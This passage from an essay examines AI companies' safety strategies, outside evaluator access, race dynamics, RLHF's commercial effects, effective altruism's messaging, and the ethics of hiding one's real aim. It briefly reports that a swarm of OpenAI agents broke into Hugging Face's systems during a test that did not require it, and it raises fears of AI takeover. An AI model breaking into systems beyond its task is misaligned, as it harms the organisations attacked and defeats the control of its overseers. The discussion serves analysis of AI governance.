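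One group's misjudgement is enough to add a company to the industry. Suppose ten groups are considering starting a careful AI company, and the world would be safer if none did. If each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that its company would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The groups that go ahead will also tend to be those that most overestimate their own influence.

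### Safety policies and laws

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stronger safeguards as its models reached specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The sequence fits Amodei's account of rivals copying good practices.

Other influences could also explain why rivals adopted such policies. The nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to several companies. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic showed that a leading company could adopt such a policy and stay in business, which probably made it easier for the others to agree. This may have brought their policies forward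 by some months, but at least one rival would very likely have written one anyway.

Anthropic has also supported regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In November, he proposed a law that would also limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself. Amodei probably got more attention than a professor making the same proposals would have, because he runs a leading company and the rules would restrict his own business.

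It is easier to credit the strategy with what Anthropic said than with what governments did. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's opposition is unlikely to have been decisive. The two most important governments were hostile to his call for the whole industry to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

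### The pledges on outside evaluators

The clearest case of influence began with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind about the speed of progress partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other reason was that over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that did not require it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

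He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He wanted companies to keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wanted outsiders to confirm that they had. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

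Altman responded the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced and said that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

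By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and company hardware at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the terms could have been worse. The companies still choose their own evaluators.

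OpenAI began in November with narrower projects. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the work is valuable, but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

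Altman was answering Amodei, so the essay almost certainly explains the timing and wording of his promise. It explains less of what OpenAI did next, because the company was under pressure to let outsiders in anyway after the Hugging Face incident. At the end of September it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the assessors, and that California had just sued the company for putting growth before safety. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's promise.

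So the strategy probably got evaluators into OpenAI sooner and gave critics a more demanding promise to hold the company to. Giving six people desks and laptops is also fairly cheap, so competition for talent and reputation can lead other companies to do the same. Getting a rival to accept a delay when an evaluator isn't satisfied would be a harder test of the strategy.

### Did the careful companies speed up the race?

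Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to pull its rivals towards better practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers Anthropic's own standards far too low, so he thinks that even getting rivals to match them would not justify encouraging the race to superintelligence.

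OpenAI provides the best evidence of acceleration. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google had built conversational models that it kept from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about ten weeks later Google announced a rival product. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023. Google had not rushed to release a chatbot until OpenAI, which had started as a safer alternative, forced it to respond, though somebody would presumably have released a good one eventually.

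We can't tell from that how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive. Public excitement brought in investors, but it also brought in regulators and safety researchers, and gave people several years to get used to the technology while it was still weak. If Google had kept better and better models to itself, the world might have had less warning.

Anthropic was more restrained at first. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It gave the public access in March 2023, after other companies' models had narrowed the gap. Restraint was easier when Anthropic had few customers. By early 2025 it was rushing to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet while competitors hurried out their own models. By late 2026 Alberto counted it as one of two companies dominating progress, so it can no longer defend itself by saying that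 it only follows the leaders.

Anthropic could in principle give up some of its lead. Amodei says the race to the top still works when a company isn't in front, though less powerfully. If a company in third place has 80% of the leader's influence and adds half as much to the speed of the field, third place may be the better position. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

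Spending is harder to attribute to Anthropic, because some of its investors would have given their money to OpenAI or Google if it had never existed. Some of the chips it uses would also have gone to its rivals, so its purchases may slow them down a little. But the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing capacity helps fund competing models from xAI, SpaceX's AI business. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public around the time Amodei called for slower progress.

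Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk's side, told the court that the first company to build artificial general intelligence, which surpasses humans at many tasks, would have a big and growing advantage. If he is right, it matters a lot whether a careful company builds it first. But rivals also have more reason to hurry, and Russell thinks the "winner take all" struggle is itself a threat to humanity. Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Without that aim, the strategy is less aggressive, but its value depends on influencing companies that may build the technology first.

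### Safety research that helps sell AI

AI companies also speed up the field through some of their safety research. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a language model they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until the second model gives its answers high scores.

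Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind in the mid-2010s. People can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write down a rule for it, so the method looked like a way to get AI systems to do what people want. RLHF was also good for business. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Later that year, the company used RLHF in ChatGPT.

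In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that much alignment research makes a catastrophe more likely. This research tries to make AI do what its developers intend, but Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power that AI gives to whoever controls it, whether a person or the AI itself. An AI with enough knowledge of biology to design new medicines will also know how to design a pandemic. Alignment research makes AI more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, so companies can sell more of it and build more powerful systems sooner.

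The safeguards may not last. Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which became far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can also adapt the techniques behind a well-behaved model for their own purposes. Nielsen calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies already pay for it, while few people pay to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have increased the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad, though he desperately hopes he's wrong.

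Some readers took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align powerful AI. He replied that alignment is probably necessary but is only part of making AI safe. He compares it to arm strength for a swimmer, who needs strong arms but will swim worse if she only lifts weights. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that a single AI system might come to dominate the world, and then everything would depend on whether it was aligned. Nielsen answered that plenty of alignment work would still get done, and that such work has so far probably brought a dominant system closer.

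Christiano defended RLHF in a 2023 essay. He argued that simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, would have worked nearly as well commercially, so his research had not sped up AI development much. He also thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. His first argument is plausible for the years after ChatGPT, when companies were looking for ways to make chatbots more useful, but it is harder to judge for the years before.

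Karnofsky sees commercial usefulness as an advantage. Companies that don't care about the risks will adopt a safety measure only if it costs them little, so he wants Anthropic to develop cheap ones that others will copy. Measures that also improve the product should spread fastest. Nielsen and Karnofsky largely agree about how this works but disagree about whether the extra safety makes up for faster AI development.

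Whether alignment research reduces the total risk from AI can depend on whether loss of control or misuse is the larger danger. Suppose the total risk is 10%, and some research lowers the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth but does nothing about misuse. Suppose it also brings advanced AI forward by a year, which adds one percentage point to the total. The research then reduces the total risk only if loss of control accounts for more than half of the original 10%.

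| Loss of control | Misuse | Risk removed | Risk added by speed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | 1.4 points | 1 point | 0.4 points safer |
| 3% | 7% | 0.6 points | 1 point | 0.4 points more dangerous |

Nielsen's two criticisms can't both fully apply to the same researcher, though. If companies would have hired somebody else to do her work, she adds little safety but also little speed, and her main mistake is not doing something more useful elsewhere. If her work does speed up AI, the market wouldn't have supplied it without her, and it may also have added real safety. The charge of causing harm therefore fits pioneers such as Christiano better than the hundreds of people who joined the field after it became profitable.

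Nielsen's practical advice doesn't depend on this charge. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. The answer can vary widely within one programme, as the assessments at OpenAI show. Goodfire will analyse models during training mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which could help them build better products. Transluce will tell the public how well OpenAI's safety tests work, which a company has much less reason to pay for.

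## What happens when the real aim is not stated

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly that they feared AI. Other people with the same fear have sometimes attracted supporters through causes that were easier to explain, such as fighting poverty or learning to think more clearly. Some of these supporters later felt tricked, while others didn't mind.

### Global poverty and the core of effective altruism

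Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. It grew out of two groups, founded in 2007, that ranked charities by how many lives they saved or improved per dollar. Gleiberman (2023) argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that the movement's core had cared about existential risk from the beginning. The press knew the movement mainly for mosquito nets, and when MacAskill published a book about the long-term future in 2022, many journalists thought it had suddenly moved from malaria to AI.

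Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, read the movement's websites for four years without taking part in the discussions. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based her paper on 4,836 of them, mostly from 2006 to 2022. About a quarter came from three online forums. The rest included tax forms, student handbooks, recordings of meetings and deleted web pages she recovered from archives. She didn't interview members because she expected them to be more candid with each other than with her. Picking quotations from so many documents can make a group look more united than it is, but she links to her sources, so readers can check the context.

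She claims that the same words had two meanings. In books and newspaper articles, "doing good" meant helping the world's poorest people, and impartiality meant caring about people no matter how far away they live. Among the core members, doing good meant reducing existential risk, especially from AI, and impartiality meant caring about people no matter how far in the future they live. Newcomers could move from the first meaning to the second in small steps. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, described its recruitment as a funnel.

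Some of the quotations are damaging. In 2011, a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to fight poverty, wrote that a new careers organisation should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only because they eventually brought more people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, thought that he and others like him should be fairly quiet about it in public.

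Defenders reply that the movement's principle is too broad to imply any one cause. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may buy mosquito nets if they think nobody can predictably influence the far future, or work on preventing extinction if they think people can. Honest people can therefore share the principle but choose different causes, and they can also change their minds. Gleiberman quotes one member who took several years to come round to existential risk and never felt duped.

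Much of the money also went to helping the poor. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2021 that about 44% of the movement's 2019 funding had gone to global health and about 10% to AI. The movement would hardly have spent that much on poverty if it had used the cause only for publicity.

This reply explains why members disagree, but not why people who already thought AI was more important would talk about malaria in public. Ord had been discussing existential risk with Bostrom since 2003, four years before he launched Giving What We Can. Nick Beckstead, who co-founded its first American chapter in 2010, talked to the media about poverty while writing about existential risk in his academic work. Both could still have sincerely supported both causes. The evidence shows that several influential people deliberately kept quiet about AI, but not that the founders invented a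 poverty movement as a cover. Gleiberman has no doubt that members sincerely believe they are doing good, and she describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill wrote on a public forum in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals and were often convinced by the arguments about existential risk.

Some members still objected when they noticed the difference. In 2017, a former employee of one of the organisations complained about people who said, with a wink, that poverty was just a way to get others in the door. Jan Kulveit, who runs summer programmes for the movement, agreed with the focus on the far future but thought the communication somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". By 2019, a guide for local organisers warned that newcomers might feel baited if they heard only about poverty and then found themselves at a talk about AI.

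Critics outside the movement were harsher. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* uses Gleiberman's research to argue that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors and new members. This claim goes further than her evidence, but it is hard to rebut in public because the movement's members had discussed what to leave out, and those discussions were still online.

### Rationality training

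The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was founded in 2012 to teach people to think more clearly. By 2020 it had held about sixty retreats of four days or more for nearly 2,000 people, who practised techniques for noticing their own errors and changing their habits. The main workshops cost $3,900. Most of the teaching was useful whatever a person cared about, but the staff also hoped to help with AI risk, and some guests went on to work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

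In December 2016, the co-founder Anna Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that AI safety was now the centre's explicit aim (Salamon, 2016). She thought progress on AI safety depended more on how well people reasoned together than on how many of them endorsed it. The centre would therefore teach thinking skills to the small groups working on existential risk and try not to push its own opinions about AI. It kept the general workshops, partly because it needed the income.

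Some readers were delighted, and others said that little had changed. One donor planned to stop giving, arguing that staff officially committed to AI risk would be tempted to teach only the methods of reasoning that led people to agree with them. A former guest who doubted MIRI's ideas about AI had been willing to attend partly because the centre seemed separate from MIRI. The centre lost some support by being candid, but it also gave people a chance to raise a sensible objection.

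In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) gives a more critical account of those years. Between 2012 and 2020, a large majority of donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because the centre recruited for MIRI or might help in other ways. She was frightened about AI all the time, so the guests she found most worth her attention were mainly those who might do good safety work, donate money or help to organise the community. When somebody criticised the centre's plans, she felt she had to change the plans, refute the critic, or prevent such criticism in future. One way to prevent it was to withhold information about how the centre worked, which protects bad plans as well as good ones.

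Former colleagues disagree about how open the staff were. In the comments on Salamon's *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), a man who worked there for three years says that some instructors had agendas that they often didn't state and sometimes put before the guests' interests. He thinks this caused no problem for more than 95% of guests. Salamon rejects the accusation and says that if she had a recruiting agenda relevant to a particular guest, she generally told them.

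The centre also ran workshops to recruit for MIRI, and stated this purpose on its website. According to a former instructor, most or all applicants had a technical interview before they came. Staff still found it uncomfortable to have deep personal conversations with participants for several days and then decide in a meeting that they weren't good enough. But the participants knew that staff were assessing them, and could decide what to reveal.

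### Bootleggers and Baptists

Effective altruists and rationality teachers were suspected of using an ordinary cause to hide a concern about extinction, while AI companies are suspected of talking about extinction to hide a wish to make money.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how moral and self-interested motives can work together. Parts of the United States banned shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers could help them quietly, without the two groups having to meet or like each other.

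A commercial ally can also change what a rule requires. In 1977, Congress made new coal-fired power stations remove a certain percentage of their sulphur pollution, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. The stations therefore needed expensive cleaning equipment whatever they burned, and had less reason to buy the cleaner coal from the western states. Environmental groups supported the rule, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the rule cost billions of dollars more than necessary. The environmentalists were right to want less sulphur pollution, but the rule they backed suited the coal producers better than the public.

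The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are company executives who would profit from rules that kept out new competitors. A few weeks earlier, Altman had suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most capable models. Andreessen also had a commercial interest, because his firm invests in start-ups that such rules might restrict.

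The founders don't seem to have invented the danger to sell products, since Legg and Altman were worried about AI before their companies had any. But sincere people can come to profit from their beliefs. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also be glad when a safety law hurts a competitor, so outsiders find it nearly impossible to identify the real motive. It is easier to work out who would be hurt by the rules a company asks for.

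### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

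Regulatory capture means a company gets the government to make or apply rules in its favour. In this version, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing rules that it can easily afford and smaller rivals can't. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He denied that the company wanted to harm start-ups, many of which were its customers. He pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that makes AI developers more open about safety. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He also stressed how much he agreed with the administration, and Nextgov's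 *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him as wanting "policy over politics".

For SB 53, the revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its competitors with rules. A start-up with $10 million in revenue is exempt from the most expensive duties, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI must all meet them. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California to weaken an earlier, stricter bill. That request is hard to reconcile with the charge, though it fits a company that wants light rules for itself.

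Other policies give more reason for suspicion. Amodei also wanted tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). He gave national security as the reason, but the limits would also hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic has since asked for much more than SB 53, including mandatory testing. If a government had to approve each powerful model before release, a new company might run out of money while it waited, even if it was exempt from the paperwork. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). It deserves a more serious answer now than in 2025, because the proposed rules could do more to keep competitors out.

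Almost everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that he said had invested in the company. Sacks suspected a commercial plan behind the safety campaign. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, suspected a political one, accusing AI safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws" for the whole country.

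### How people react to mixed and hidden motives

People can be hard on someone who does good for selfish reasons. In one of the four experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (2014), by the psychologists George Newman and Daylian Cain, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They rated him as less moral when she worked in a homeless shelter than when she worked in a coffee shop, even though at the shelter he was helping homeless people. The difference disappeared among participants who read both versions, apparently because the comparison reminded them that he could have done no good at all.

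This is a problem for any indirect route that makes money, because someone who learns that a safety company also pays its founders well may think worse of it than of a company that never claimed to help anyone. But the experiment also suggests that reminding people what the founders would otherwise be doing can counter this reaction.

Companies can also reduce suspicion by admitting that they benefit. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003) by asking participants to judge a company that supported a good cause. Participants thought worst of the company when it obviously stood to gain but claimed to act only for the public. The damage largely went away if the company acknowledged its own benefit. Participants seem to have objected more to the false claim than to the benefit itself. Anthropic might therefore face less suspicion if it conceded that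 some of its policies would help its business than if it denied this.

Active deception does more lasting harm. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied this in *Promises and Lies* (2006), using a game with several rounds. In each round, a player could keep some money or pass it to a partner. Any money passed on was tripled, and the partner could return half or keep it all. When partners kept the money at first but then returned half for several rounds, players came to trust them again. When partners had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and a series of fair returns.

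These experiments used small sums and invented stories, so they are only a rough guide to how donors would feel after years in a movement. The liars in the trust game also made false promises, whereas a charity that says nothing about its interest in AI may have made no promises. But not all supporters will see that difference. A woman who gave to a poverty group because she thought its leaders cared most about poverty may feel lied to, even if nobody told her that they did.

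### Do warnings about extinction put people off?

Advocates who avoid mentioning extinction usually worry that people will find it too strange to take seriously and that it will distract them from harms that are already happening. In June 2023, the journal Nature raised the second worry in an editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI's potential to cause catastrophe, its present harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried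 about present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Advocates on both sides can use this result. Those who want to talk about extinction needn't fear crowding out concern for other problems, at least among people who have just read a few headlines. Advocates who prefer to start with jobs or discrimination can point out that people already worry about these problems. But the experiments couldn't show whether someone worried about lost jobs will later support measures against extinction. A law against biased hiring software, for example, would do little about an AI that escapes human control.

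Climate campaigners have faced the same choice for longer, and the research on it is mixed. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain et al., 2016) reports a survey of more than 6,000 people in 24 countries. People who expected climate action to bring economic development or a more caring society were more willing to act, whether or not they thought climate change was important. This finding may overstate the case for talking about co-benefits, because people who already like climate action may expect more good to come of it.

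Experiments have been less encouraging. In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath gave Americans arguments for climate policy based on the economy, health or community instead of the usual arguments about climate risk. Support hardly changed. Perhaps most people had already heard these arguments or made up their minds.

Appeals to the future have done no worse. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, but only by 2.6%, and none of the eleven increased the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting. Future generations in this study meant children who would grow up in the next few decades,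 so it doesn't show that people will act for the sake of those living a million years from now.

A short message has little effect whatever its content, which weakens one argument for hiding the real aim. An advocate who appealed to health or jobs and left out extinction would be taking a large risk with her reputation for a gain of one or two percentage points. She might be tempted if the appeal would win twice as many supporters.

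### Plain speech or familiar reasons

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that people who fear AI should say so loudly and often. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners will find talk of extinction embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it, but are more likely to take it seriously if it is presented as a sensible worry that many experts share. He thinks this applies especially to people who work on AI policy, who often talk about smaller dangers than the ones they believe in.

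Part of Soares's evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Several prominent people outside the field endorsed it before publication, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. This shows that a blunt warning doesn't put off every serious person. But publishers print only praise, and people who found the argument absurd had no reason to write to them. Soares has also spent years among people who choose to listen to him, so he may overestimate how well bluntness works on a busy senator.

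Timing could explain some of the success. In 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that existential risk couldn't be the public face of effective altruism, because only "sending money to Africa" was immediately recognisable as good. That was advice about one movement's image, so co-writing the book ten years later didn't contradict it. Still, most people in 2015 had never used an AI system that could hold a conversation, and a warning that sounded like science fiction then was an ordinary newspaper story by 2025.

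There is a good case for starting with what listeners already care about. A health minister can fund a wastewater network because it will detect flu, without having an opinion about the long-term future. An advocate who tells her about flu is giving her a true and sufficient reason, so it would be odd to insist on a harder argument. Shulman and Thornley showed that some protection against catastrophes may be worth buying just to benefit people alive today.

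Familiar reasons work less well when the advocate wants people to stay for years and change what they work on. According to Gleiberman, the Centre for Effective Altruism found that simplified publicity attracted people who didn't share the community's goals. Some of the supporters it brought in wanted to fight poverty, and still did after they had heard about AI. From about 2017, the Centre put more effort into long conversations with fewer people.

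A simple calculation shows when silence about a project's real aim is likely to backfire. Suppose 20% of listeners would support the project if they knew its real aim, and 30% would if they heard only a more familiar reason. Suppose also that two thirds of that 30% would leave if they discovered the real aim.

| Chance that supporters find out | Support that remains, on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
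| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

On these made-up numbers, silence works better only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. A single conversation with a minister may well stay below that. A movement with thousands of members who debate strategy on public forums won't, and the table leaves out people who hear about the affair and never join. But if only a tenth of supporters would leave, silence would work better even if everyone found out, because 27% would remain. The result therefore depends heavily on whether members like the one who never felt duped are typical. Gleiberman's quotations show that both reactions exist, but not how common each is.

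Advocates can also mention the real aim briefly and then spend most of their time on the familiar one. The 2019 guide for effective altruism groups recommended roughly this. Some listeners will lose interest when they hear about AI, but the others can't later say that they weren't told the real aim.

An organisation that has attracted people with a more popular cause may find it hard to drop that cause. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, would have liked effective altruism to give up nearly all its work that wasn't aimed at the long-term future, but saw reasons not to. The main one, he wrote in a comment that Techdirt reproduces, was that this would break "implicit promises" the movement had made to the outside world.

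## Whether it is wrong to leave the real aim unstated

Baum thinks it doesn't matter if people lower existential risk for their own reasons, because the far future benefits just the same. He also considers it courteous to find out what people care about and fit the far future into that. He says it can be disrespectful to expect them to drop everything because some research concluded that the far future matters more.

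The point about motives concerns the people who do the work, such as a hospital that buys better tests for its own patients. What the seller should have told the hospital is a separate question, and the appeal to courtesy only partly answers it. People are glad to be asked what they want, but less so if the person asking is looking for a way to hide another aim.

Baum predicts that people will rarely mind that their actions also help the far future, and that most will see it as a nice extra. If he is right, an advocate loses little by telling them. But she can hardly describe her silence as a courtesy to people who would mind.

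### One pitch in four versions

Suppose a founder wants $2 million from an investor for a company that makes testing machines for hospitals. Each machine costs $10,000 to make, sells for $15,000 and detects twenty common infections. For another $2,000 per machine, she can add parts that also detect pathogens nobody has seen before. She is starting the company because she fears an engineered pandemic, so she intends to add them. If hospitals won't pay more for the extra parts, the profit on each machine falls by 40%, from $5,000 to $3,000.

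She can give the investor a true reason that isn't her own. She tells him that hospitals need faster tests and that he could make a lot of money. She also mentions that she is doing it to stop pandemics and plans to add the extra parts.

She can keep silent. She makes the same case for the profits and leaves out the pandemic, and he doesn't ask.

She can mislead him without saying anything false. He asks why she gave up a university job, and she replies that the market for hospital tests is growing by 15% a year. That is true, but she wants him to conclude that she came for the money.

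Or she can lie. He asks whether she has any goal that could compete with profit, and she says no.

The first pitch is open, the silent one is undeclared, and the other two are deceptive. The open pitch is sincere even though profit isn't the founder's motive, as long as she believes the investment is a good one for the investor. In the same way, a vegetarian can recommend a steakhouse to a visitor who loves steak, provided the steak is good.

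### The case for secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he held that the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he drew the awkward conclusion that an act can be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly, because people who learned of it might copy it badly or stop respecting a useful rule. It can also be right to teach one group something that it would be wrong to teach another. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Sidgwick thought utilitarians should keep quiet about the doctrine itself, since it is useful for most people to believe that secrecy can't make a bad act good.

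Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Henry Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that anyone who judges acts only by their consequences has to accept some esoteric morality, in which an act can be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. In one of their examples, a soldier who has deserted faces an automatic life sentence and begs a general for mercy because he has two small children. Only one or two people know what happened, and the general trusts them. He moves the soldier behind the lines, swears everyone to silence and orders his officers to destroy the records. The children keep their father and the army fights as well as before. If news of the pardon spread, other fathers might desert, so it would have been wrong to grant it openly.

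The founder could reason in the same way. Investors would trust all founders less if they learned that founders hide their goals, but a secret that never comes out doesn't reduce anyone's trust. If the $2 million makes a pandemic less likely, even the lie might be right.

But the general has far fewer people to worry about. The founder has engineers who know why the extra parts are there, years of emails, and an investor who can read the parts list. Altman presumably didn't expect that what he wrote to Musk in 2015 would become public through a court case. Sidgwick's argument for the most extreme acts requires a reasonable expectation of perfect secrecy, which almost no company can have.

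De Lazari-Radek and Singer themselves think people should avoid esoteric morality in most cases. They argue that a society works better when its members share a moral code and can rely on each other to follow it, and that elites easily convince themselves that their privileges serve everybody. Another of their reasons applies even to secrets that are never discovered. Some utilitarians think what matters is whether people get what they want, whether or not they know it. On that view, an investor who wants founders to be honest with him is worse off when one lies to him, even if he never finds out.

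Singer has given an example from his own work. He argued in 1972 that well-off people should give the poor everything they can spare, but later he sometimes suggested 10% of income. In an interview reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked him whether the 10% figure was a case of esoteric morality. Singer agreed that it was, assuming an easy standard raises more money than a demanding one. He would tell anyone who questioned the figure that they should give more. He also said he had not endorsed 10% in recent years, and that his current scale rises to a third of income for the highest earners.

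In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a true utilitarian has to hide what utilitarianism demands whenever the truth would put listeners off. Peter Singer's secrecy is mild because he is willing to explain himself. But by defending secrecy in print, he has given people who were already suspicious, like Caplan, a reason to doubt his other public statements too, including the sincere ones.

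Walker also asked for a historical case in which such a secret had worked. Singer was sure that some existed, but the case that came to mind was the invasion of Iraq, which he considers a catastrophe. Walker pointed out that successful secrets may have stayed hidden, so the remembered failures are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The governor's residence

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. The governors teach the local people simple rules and quietly break them when they think they know better. In *The point of view of the universe* (2009), an essay on Sidgwick that first appeared in 1982, Williams traced the problem to a split within the theorist, who has to live by ordinary loyalty and honesty while also judging them from outside as tools.

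Singer agrees that the governors were wrong to think themselves wiser than the people they ruled and entitled to rule them, but he denies that everyone who keeps a moral secret must think this way. The founder, for example, has no power over the investor, who can turn her down and probably knows more about business than she does. Williams's objection therefore applies less strongly to her than it would to a government.

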